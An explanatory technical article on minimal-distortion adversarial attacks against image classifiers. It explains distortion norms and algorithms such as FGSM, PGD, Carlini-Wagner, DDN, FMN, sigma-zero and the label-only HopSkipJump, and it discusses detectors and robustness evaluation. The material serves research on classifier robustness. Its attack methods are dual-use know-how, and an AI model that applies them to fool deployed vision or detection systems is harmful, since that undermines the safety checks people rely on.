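# Minimal-distortion adversarial attacks on image classifiers: measuring and comparing distortion

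## Adversarial images and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, gives it the wrong label. For example, a person looking at an altered photograph of a bottle of laundry detergent still sees detergent, but the classifier labels it a cup. The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the altered picture and the original, and the distortion is the size of the perturbation under some stated measure. Much of the research on adversarial images is about how small the distortion can be while still changing the label.

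The answer matters to people who build classifiers because a classifier that fails after a tiny change is fragile. It also matters to people who build attacks because they usually rank attacks by it. Researchers also take low distortion as a hint that neither a person nor an automatic detector would notice the change. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, call distortion only a weak measure of whether either would notice.

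### What a classifier computes

A digital image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour picture. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every number to lie between 0 and 1, as does later work. An image $x$ with $n$ such values is then a point in the box $[0,1]^n$. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $n = 32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$.

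The classifier turns these values into one score per class, called a logit. With $C$ classes, the logits are $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit, $\arg\max_c f_c(x)$. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities or confidences. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the label stays the same.

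Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 4.1 for "cat", 3.9 for "dog" and much less for every other class. It labels the image "cat", but a perturbation that raises the dog score by 0.3 without affecting the cat score changes the label to "dog". If the perturbation is added gradually, the two scores tie when the dog score has risen by 0.2. The images at which the classifier switches from one label to another make up its decision boundary, and every successful perturbation moves an image across it.

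Most attacks use a gradient to decide how to change the image. They start from a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on an image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training a network also uses a gradient, but it is taken with respect to the weights and used to adjust them, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Both computations take one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Each pass counts as a query, the usual unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

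### Two discoveries in 2013

By 2004, researchers were fooling simple spam filters by changing a few words in an email. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two groups with independently discovering gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013. The two groups had different aims and formulated different problems.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, let the attacker move a sample at most a distance $d_{\max}$ from its starting point. Within that limit, the attack used gradient descent to push the sample as far as possible into the wrong class. Battista Biggio's computer security group at the University of Cagliari tested it on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. They considered stopping as soon as the sample crossed the decision boundary, but rejected this because a defender could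 undo such an attack by shifting the decision threshold a little.

Christian Szegedy's group wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, according to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

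### Four ways to measure a perturbation

"Smallest" needs a measure. The common ones are the $L_p$ norms. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows without limit it approaches the largest single change, which is the $L_\infty$ norm. $L_0$ is the number of entries that changed at all (strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was). Take a grey picture of four pixels and two ways of altering it:

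| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pixel | 0.03, 0, −0.04, 0 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.02, 0.02 |
| $L_0$ | 2 | 4 |
| $L_1$ | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $L_2$ | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Perturbation A is smaller under $L_0$ and $L_1$, while B is smaller under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. An attack that minimises one norm may therefore not do well on another, and a claim of "minimal distortion" means little unless the norm is known. An attack that minimises $L_0$ or $L_1$ tends to change a few pixels a lot, whereas $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks spread faint changes over the whole image. When measuring $L_0$ in colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, while other authors count each changed value separately.

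The norms also differ in scale. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference limits for CIFAR-10 of 12 under $L_1$, 0.5 under $L_2$ and 8/255 under $L_\infty$. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 would give an $L_2$ norm of about 1.7 and an $L_1$ norm of about 96, both far over the limits for those norms.

### The two problems

The 2013 papers correspond to two optimisation problems that the field still works on. In the first, the attacker has a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest distortion allowed, and makes the classifier as wrong as possible without exceeding it:

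$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

In the second, the attacker insists on a wrong label and makes the distortion as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition in each problem keeps the result a valid image. Methods for the first problem are called fixed-budget attacks, and methods for the second are called minimum-norm attacks. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) treat them as two ways of settling the same trade-off, in which a larger perturbation makes the classifier more confident in its mistake.

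### Basic fixed-budget attacks: FGSM and PGD

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the gradient on the four-pixel picture is (2, −0.5, −3, 0.1) and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the result is perturbation B from the table. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.02 × (2 + 0.5 + 3 + 0.1), or 0.112. If the loss were linear, no perturbation with an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.02 could raise it more.

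That effect is small on four pixels. But for a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the same step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while the $L_\infty$ norm stays at $\varepsilon$. A large photograph has over a hundred thousand values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was the main reason adversarial images exist.

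Their experiments used the networks of 2014. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 produced error rates of 99.9% in one simple classifier and 89.4% in a deeper network. A quarter of the full brightness range is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%. For one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in a thousand classes, a budget of 0.007 was enough to cause an error. That is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

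The attack's success does not prove that the explanation is correct. Many networks are only piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which ordinary images and their FGSM versions lay on different linear pieces, with the FGSM direction crossing more pieces than a random direction. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the network's behavior farther from that image. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

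That is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, brings the picture back to the nearest point within the budget. Under $L_\infty$ the projection is simple clipping: if a pixel began at 0.50, the budget is 0.02 and a step takes it to 0.53, it goes back to 0.52. FGSM is the case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

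PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that is better than its neighbours but not the best. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated perturbations with much higher loss might exist. The public ranking RobustBench nevertheless relies on AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, because one attack can miss a perturbation that another finds.

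### A yes or no, or a distance

A fixed-budget attack shows only whether each image's label flips within the budget. With a budget of 8/255, an image that flips at 1/255 and an image that flips only at 7.9/255 both count as successes. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and these distances give the success rate at every budget. If five images flip at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the attack succeeds on 60% of them at a budget of 0.5 and on 80% at a budget of 1. Plotting this share against the budget gives the success curve, and plotting one minus the share gives the robustness curve.

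*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people testing defences, recommends drawing such curves and points out that minimum-norm attacks produce them with little computation, by sorting the distances and sweeping a threshold through them. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. It can also produce distances if a binary search is used to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds on a given image, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but this multiplies the computation. To draw a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per model and join the points with straight lines.

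Neither kind of answer proves that a network is safe. A "no" means only that this attack failed, and a distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, since a better attack might find a closer adversarial image. Weak attacks made defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, look effective, because it cut their success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then used stronger attacks on networks trained this way and succeeded on every image.

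Biggio and Roli object to judging security by minimal perturbations. They argue that a real attacker who could change an image further would do so, aiming for a confident mistake, so minimal perturbations measure a classifier's sensitivity but reveal little about the worst case. Part of this objection applies only to mean distances, which hide the worst case. The full set of distances gives the success rate at every distortion budget, which is the curve Biggio and Roli themselves ask for. (Both co-wrote *Adversarial Frontiers*, which builds its curves from minimum-norm attacks.) Their point about confidence is harder to answer. An image just across the decision boundary may stop working after a slight change to the classifier, and it is less likely to fool a second classifier.

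### Targets and access

The formulas above describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label will do. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "cup". This requirement can raise the minimum distortion but not lower it, because every perturbation that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. The increase depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. Targets can also help the search for an untargeted attack. Scionis and colleagues steer some runs towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn and accept any wrong label found along the way.

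Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST explains that studying this case tests a system against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes score-based access, where the answer includes confidences, from decision-based access, where it is only the label. This makes a large difference in practice. An attacker who sees confidences can change a pixel slightly and estimate the gradient from how the scores move. If the attacker sees only the label, a small change usually reveals nothing, except close to the decision boundary, where it may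 change the label.

An attacker without access to the weights can also train a substitute classifier, attack it with exact gradients and hope that the resulting image fools the real classifier, as Biggio and colleagues described in their original paper. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. An attacker with full access can do everything the others can, so white-box attacks should find the smallest distortions, and most comparisons of distortion use them.

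### Detectors

A defender can add a detector instead of making the classifier harder to fool. A detector is a test that flags images as adversarial before or alongside classification. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag images whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of adversarial images flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake.

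When adversarial images are rare, the false positive rate can determine whether a detector is usable. Suppose a website receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and uses a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 90 of the adversarial images, along with 4,995 ordinary ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger perturbations are easier to detect. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for a humanoid robot's vision system that rejected images whose internal representation in the network lay far from those of the training examples. The detector worked only against small perturbations. With a larger budget, the attack made an image's representation indistinguishable from those of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like that class. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a newer detector on CIFAR-10 at ten budgets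 from 0.01 to 0.1. The attacks were detector-unaware, meaning that they targeted only the classifier, whereas a detector-aware attack targets both the classifier and the detector. The newer detector combines two scores. As the budget grew, one generally became better at distinguishing adversarial images from ordinary ones, while the other often became worse.

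## How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack can get information about the decision boundary only by testing one image at a time. Computing the smallest perturbation exactly takes too long for a large neural network. A short formula gives the exact answer for a linear classifier, and several attacks on neural networks apply that formula repeatedly.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

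Take two classes, and let the margin $m$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. If the scores are linear in the pixel values, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta = w_1\delta_1 + \dots + w_n\delta_n$, where $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th value. To reach the decision boundary, the perturbation must lower the margin by $m$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do:

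$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w\rVert_q\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The norm with exponent $q$ is called the dual of the norm with exponent $p$. $L_2$ is its own dual, while $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are duals of each other. Some perturbation always achieves equality, so the distance to the boundary is exactly

$$\min \lVert\delta\rVert_p = \frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert_q}.$$

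For two pixels with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 1, this gives:

| Norm to minimise | Dual norm of the weights | Distance to the boundary | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ | 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| $L_\infty$ | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 0.143 | (−0.143, −0.143) |
| $L_1$ | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by 1. The $L_2$ solution changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, the $L_\infty$ solution changes both equally, and the $L_1$ solution changes only the pixel with the larger weight.

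With more than two classes, the attack computes this distance for every wrong class and takes the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary is not always the one with the second-highest score. For example, if class A trails the predicted class by 1 and the weight difference has a norm of 5, its boundary is 0.2 away. Class B could trail by 1.5 and still have a closer boundary, 0.15 away, if its weight difference has a norm of 10.

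The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. Suppose the two pixels start at 0.50 and 0.05. The $L_2$ solution would take the second pixel below zero, and clipping it at zero leaves a perturbation of (−0.12, −0.05), which lowers the margin by only 0.56. The best valid perturbation is (−0.267, −0.05), with a norm of 0.27.

### Repeated linearisation: DeepFool and FAB

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear at each step. The attack computes the scores and their gradients at the current image and uses the gradients as the weights in the formula above. It moves the image to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries and repeats from there until the label changes. Because the steps often end exactly on the boundary, the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. In the paper's experiments, it usually needed fewer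 than three steps.

DeepFool works like Newton's method for solving equations. It finds a point on the boundary quickly, but not necessarily the one nearest the original image. Consider an invented example with two pixels, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the pixels and the margin is $1 - a - 0.5b - 2b^2$. At the original image, the margin is half as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first, so DeepFool takes the step (0.8, 0.4), which has an $L_2$ norm of 0.89. The margin there is −0.32, so the label has changed and the attack stops. This step overshoots the boundary, which is only 0.71 from the original image in that direction. The nearest boundary point is in a different direction, at about (0.20, 0.52), and is 0.56 away.

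*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which addresses both errors. Like DeepFool, FAB replaces the nearest boundary with a flat one. It then finds two points on this flat boundary, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the original, and uses a weighted average of them as the next image. In the two-pixel example, if FAB linearises the margin at DeepFool's final point, the point closest to the original is (0.24, 0.51), at a distance of 0.57, which is already close to the true minimum.

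FAB does not jump straight to that point, because the flat approximation is reliable only near the current image. With $d_i$ and $d_0$ for the distances of the current and the original image from the flat boundary, the weight on the original's projection is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{d_i}{d_i + d_0},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

Croce and Hein set the cap $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB also steps slightly past the flat boundary, by 5% on those datasets, to make the label more likely to change. Whenever the label changes, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. After the last iteration, it uses three forward passes to search the line between the best adversarial image and the original for a boundary crossing closer to the original. FAB accounts for the pixel limits when it computes each projection, whereas DeepFool ignores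 them and clips afterwards.

These additions require more computation. Each iteration takes two forward passes and a backward pass, and the backward pass must compute a gradient for every class. That is manageable with ten classes but slow with ImageNet's thousand, so Croce and Hein also provide a version that linearises only the boundary with one chosen wrong class. Neither version is sure to find the minimum, because a curved boundary can have several points that are closer to the original than their neighbours are, and the attack may end at one that isn't the closest overall. Random restarts help, and FAB begins each new run at a random point half as far from the original as the best adversarial image found so far.

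### A penalty with a searched weight

Szegedy's group took another route in 2013. Instead of insisting on a wrong label, they added a penalty for the right one and minimised the sum of distortion and penalty. Carlini and Wagner developed this into an attack that became the standard for low $L_2$ distortion. For a target class $t$ it solves

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

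The penalty $g$ is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. With $\kappa = 0$, their usual setting, the penalty is zero once the target has the highest score. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's score to exceed the others by a margin, which makes the mistake more confident but increases the distortion.

The weight $c$ determines whether the attack reaches the boundary. In the linear example with weights (3, 4), moving a distance $s$ in the best direction lowers the margin by $5s$, so the attack minimises $s^2 + c\max(1 - 5s, 0)$. If $c$ is below 0.08, the minimum lies at $s = 2.5c$, short of the boundary. At $c = 0.04$, for example, the search stops halfway. If $c$ is 0.08 or more, the minimum lies at exactly $s = 0.2$, the smallest distance that reaches the boundary.

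In theory, then, any large $c$ would work, but in practice gradient descent takes steps of finite size and can overshoot the boundary. Suppose $c$ is 8, the learning rate is 0.01 and the search has reached $s = 0.19$. The next step of plain gradient descent goes to 0.59, almost three times the distance to the boundary. The penalty is now zero, and the distortion term pulls the image back by only 2% per step. The image takes 54 steps to come back inside the boundary, and then the penalty pushes it out again. Zhang and colleagues describe the same oscillation in the real attack. With many pixels, a large $c$ also makes the first steps follow whatever direction reduces the penalty fastest, regardless of distortion.

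On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger perturbations. The smallest $c$ that worked gave a result within 5% of the best in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They therefore search for that value separately for each image, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round. This takes 200,000 steps, or about 400,000 queries, per image. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, likewise runs a full minimisation for each value of $c$ and records the closest adversarial image so far.

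No single value of $c$ can replace the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the attack was run on MNIST, the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000. Networks trained on adversarial images often needed higher values.

The attack keeps pixels within their limits by a change of variables, writing each pixel of the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searching over the $w_i$. Carlini and Wagner also tried clipping pixels to this range, either after each step or inside the objective. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel far above 1 has zero gradient and the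 search cannot bring it back. For the best penalties, however, the choice among these methods made little difference.

### Flat gradients

The choice of penalty mattered more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven, and the best gave perturbations about three times smaller than the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers minimise in training and earlier papers had recommended for attacks.

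Cross-entropy fails because it is nearly flat around an image that the network classifies confidently. The size of its gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial image, roughly half a million times larger. A weight on the cross-entropy term that is large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary. The logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a penalty built from their differences keeps a steadier balance with the distortion.

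The same flatness can stop a fixed-budget attack. When one logit leads the others by 20, softmax gives each of the others a probability of about $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, and the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks in proportion. With a lead of 200, the factor is about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Multiplying all logits by ten would raise the lead from 20 to 200 without changing any predicted label.

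Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that its developers had trained with a new loss as a defence. With a budget of up to 8/255 per pixel value, PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 90.2% of images correctly classified, and changing its step size made no difference. When they divided the logits by a million and ran PGD again, accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget and to 2.5% with steps of half the budget. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any rescaling, because its distance formula divides a difference of logits by the gradient of that difference, which cancels any factor common to all the logits.

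The gap between 12.9% and 2.5% comes from the step size alone. To choose fair settings for PGD in their comparisons, Croce and Hein tried step sizes from the full budget down to 1/75 of it. The best value on average was a tenth of the budget under $L_\infty$, a quarter under $L_2$ and half under $L_1$. An attacker who reuses a setting for a different norm or network may conclude that a classifier is robust when the attack was poorly tuned.

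### A radius that shrinks and grows: DDN and FMN

The search for $c$ is the slow part of the penalty method. Rony and colleagues removed it with an attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, which chooses the direction of the perturbation by gradient and its length by a simple rule. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scale it to a fixed length and add it to the perturbation.
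2. If the current image is adversarial, multiply the radius by $1 - \gamma$. If not, multiply it by $1 + \gamma$.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its $L_2$ norm equals the new radius, then clip the pixels to the valid range (and, if the attacker wishes, round them).

The attack scales the gradient to a fixed length, so a tiny gradient near the original image is not a problem unless it is exactly zero. The attack returns the closest adversarial image it found.

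In the linear example the boundary is 0.2 away. Suppose the direction is already right, the pixel limits have no effect, the radius starts at 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.05. After 31 successes the radius is 0.204, and the next multiplication reduces it to 0.194, which is too small to reach the boundary. From then on the attack alternates between failure and success, with successful radii of 0.2034, 0.2029, 0.2024 and so on. Each pair of one shrinkage and one growth multiplies the radius by $1 - \gamma^2$, or 0.9975, so the attack takes two iterations to reduce the radius by a quarter of a percent.

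Even so, DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN also found smaller perturbations.

DDN works only for $L_2$. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ with an attack known as FMN. DDN always stretches the perturbation to the full radius, which hampers the search for a good direction in norms that favour few changes. FMN treats the radius as an upper limit and cuts back only perturbations that exceed it. Under $L_0$ with a limit of 50, for example, it keeps the 50 largest changes and sets the others to zero.

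FMN also replaces cross-entropy with a difference of logits, and it starts better. Until it finds a first adversarial image, it sets the radius with the linear formula, as the size of the current perturbation plus the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the linear example this gives exactly 0.2 at once, where DDN needs some thirty iterations to come down from 1. After the first success it shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, but with a $\gamma$ that declines over the run:

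$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the current iteration and $K$ the last. The oscillation starts at a width of $\gamma_0$ and narrows to $\gamma_K$. If $\gamma$ falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the radius changes by 5% per iteration at first and by 0.1% at the end. If $\gamma$ becomes small before the direction is right, the attack can end up precisely measuring the distance to a poor point on the boundary. Pintor and colleagues say that FMN tends to reach a good local optimum if it has enough iterations and the steps become small enough. An attacker can also start FMN from an image of another class, after moving that image towards the original with ten steps of binary search.

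### Moving along the boundary

An attack that repeatedly crosses the decision boundary spends about half its iterations on images that the classifier still labels correctly. Zhang and colleagues designed Boundary Projection, their attack in *Walking on the Edge*, to stay mostly on the adversarial side and move along the boundary.

The attack's first stage only has to cross the decision boundary, so it follows the scaled gradient with steps that start small and grow until the label changes. The second stage splits the perturbation into one part along the gradient of the loss, which keeps the label wrong, and another at right angles to it, which runs along the boundary. As long as the boundary is nearly flat, the part along the boundary adds distortion without helping to keep the label wrong, so the attack shortens that part and leaves the other unchanged.

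In the two-pixel example, the straight line back from DeepFool's result met the boundary at (0.64, 0.32), a distance of 0.71. The perturbation at that point has two perpendicular parts, one of length 0.59 along the gradient and one of length 0.40 along the boundary. Removing the second part completely leaves a perturbation of length 0.59, and the image is still misclassified. Repeating the procedure brings the distance towards 0.56.

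Boundary Projection removes the sideways part gradually. Each sideways move aims for a fraction of the current distortion, and that fraction rises towards 1 during the run, so the moves become smaller. If the boundary curves the other way, a sideways move can return the image to its true class. The attack then moves along the gradient to leave that class again, accepting slightly more distortion. In the paper's ImageNet tests, the method needed only 20 iterations, compared with 100 for DDN. Like the other gradient methods, it can still settle at a point that is only locally nearest to the original image.

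### A smooth stand-in for counting pixels

None of these methods suits the $L_0$ norm directly. The norm counts changed values, and this count stays the same when an already changed value moves a little, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their $L_2$ attack repeatedly, each time restoring the pixels that contributed least and freezing them at their original values. This requires many full attacks, and the method cannot unfreeze a pixel that it froze too early.

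Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

A value that changes by 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, nearly a full count of 1. One that changes by 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged one adds nothing. The function is useful because its slope is about 20 at a change of 0.02 but only about 0.07 at 0.3, so gradient descent pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones.

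The sigma-zero attack adds this sum, divided by the number of pixel values, to a loss that is zero whenever the label is wrong. While the label is right, the loss pushes the image towards the decision boundary, and after the label changes, the attack only has to reduce the sum. Because it alternates between these two steps, it doesn't need to search for a weight like Carlini and Wagner's $c$.

A smooth function leaves many changes that are tiny but not zero, and each would still count as a changed value. Sigma-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises after a success and falls after a failure, the reverse of DDN's radius, and the adjustments get smaller over the run. In one illustration, the network still classified a photograph of a frog correctly with 2,813 changed values. Later in the run, it classified the photograph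 as a chameleon with 1,381 changed values, and in the end with 52.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, sigma-zero's median perturbation changed 11 of the 3,072 values and took about 2,000 queries. Like the other attacks, it isn't guaranteed to find the true $L_0$ minimum, because that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Sigma-zero starts from the original image, so it doesn't need an adversarial image to begin with, as the Brendel–Bethge attack does to move along the boundary. On the same network, Brendel–Bethge succeeded on only 14.7% of images with its usual starting procedure, and on all of them when Cinà and colleagues supplied a suitable starting image.

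### Turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack

Researchers have tuned fixed-budget attacks for years. One of the strongest is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and is part of AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues adapt APGD to search for small perturbations in a single run, and call the result APGD-min.

The adaptation of APGD takes most of its parts from FMN. The linear formula gives the first radius. The radius then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and expands after a failure, with a rate of change that declines along a cosine curve. The updates within the radius are still those of APGD.

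A fixed step size makes the search cruder as the radius shrinks, because a step of 0.02 is 10% of a radius of 0.2 but 40% of a radius of 0.05. APGD-min therefore scales the step with the radius. At set checkpoints it can also halve the step and restart from the best adversarial image. Like APGD for that norm, the $L_1$ version changes only a fraction of the pixels at each step, uses no momentum and projects exactly onto the images that satisfy both the $L_1$ limit and the pixel limits.

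The seven attacks that Scionis and colleagues pooled in 2026 show which ideas are still in use. Four are DDN, FMN, sigma-zero and APGD-min. The other three descend from the penalty method but adjust the penalty's weight during the run. The pool does not include DeepFool, FAB or the original Carlini–Wagner attack. Because any of the seven can stop at a poor local solution, the pool includes repeated runs of five of them from random starting points.

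### Searches that see only the label

All these attacks need gradients. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still search for a small perturbation, but must query the model repeatedly to do so.

The Boundary Attack of 2018 starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong. At each step, it tries a random change that brings this image closer to the original and queries the classifier with the result. It keeps the change if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary towards the original. Discarding the rejected changes wastes information, because each one reveals a direction in which the boundary is close.

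Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make use of that information. Their attack first adds random noise to the original until the label changes, and then uses binary search to find a point $x_t$ on the boundary between the two images. It repeats three steps from there. In the first, it estimates the direction of the gradient by submitting $B$ images around $x_t$, each a small distance $r$ away in a random direction $u_b$:

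$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + r u_b)\,u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the average points away from the true class. In the second step, the attack moves in that direction, choosing a step length that keeps the label wrong. In the third, it searches the line back towards the original for the boundary. The new crossing is usually closer than the old one.

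The probes must be short and start from the boundary, where a small change can flip the label. The error from the boundary's curvature grows with $r^2 n^2$, where $r$ is the probe length and $n$ is the number of pixel values, so the probe length must shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Probes for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels must be about 87 times shorter than those for a CIFAR-10 image.

Short probes do not remove the randomness. If the boundary is flat, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction is roughly

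$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi n/(2B)}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, with $n = 3{,}072$, the cosine between the estimated and exact directions is 0.14 with 100 probes, 0.41 with 1,000 and 0.82 with 10,000, where 1 would be a perfect estimate. An attacker with full access gets the exact direction with two queries. With 1,000 queries in total, a label-only attacker can make fewer than ten moves at 100 probes each and can't quite complete one move at 1,000 probes, so it finds larger perturbations when it has fewer queries.

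Queries are limited in practice. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted up to 1,800 requests a minute, and such services charge for each request. An operator can also block a user who submits many nearly identical pictures. Using the discarded information helps. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump found smaller median perturbations than the Boundary Attack and succeeded more often. It also reports that HopSkipJump did better on defended MNIST networks when both attacks had the same number of queries.

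Chen and colleagues proved that the $L_2$ version of the attack, given exact gradients and a smooth boundary between two classes, converges to a point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. Points other than the nearest one also have this property, so the proof does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, even with unlimited queries.

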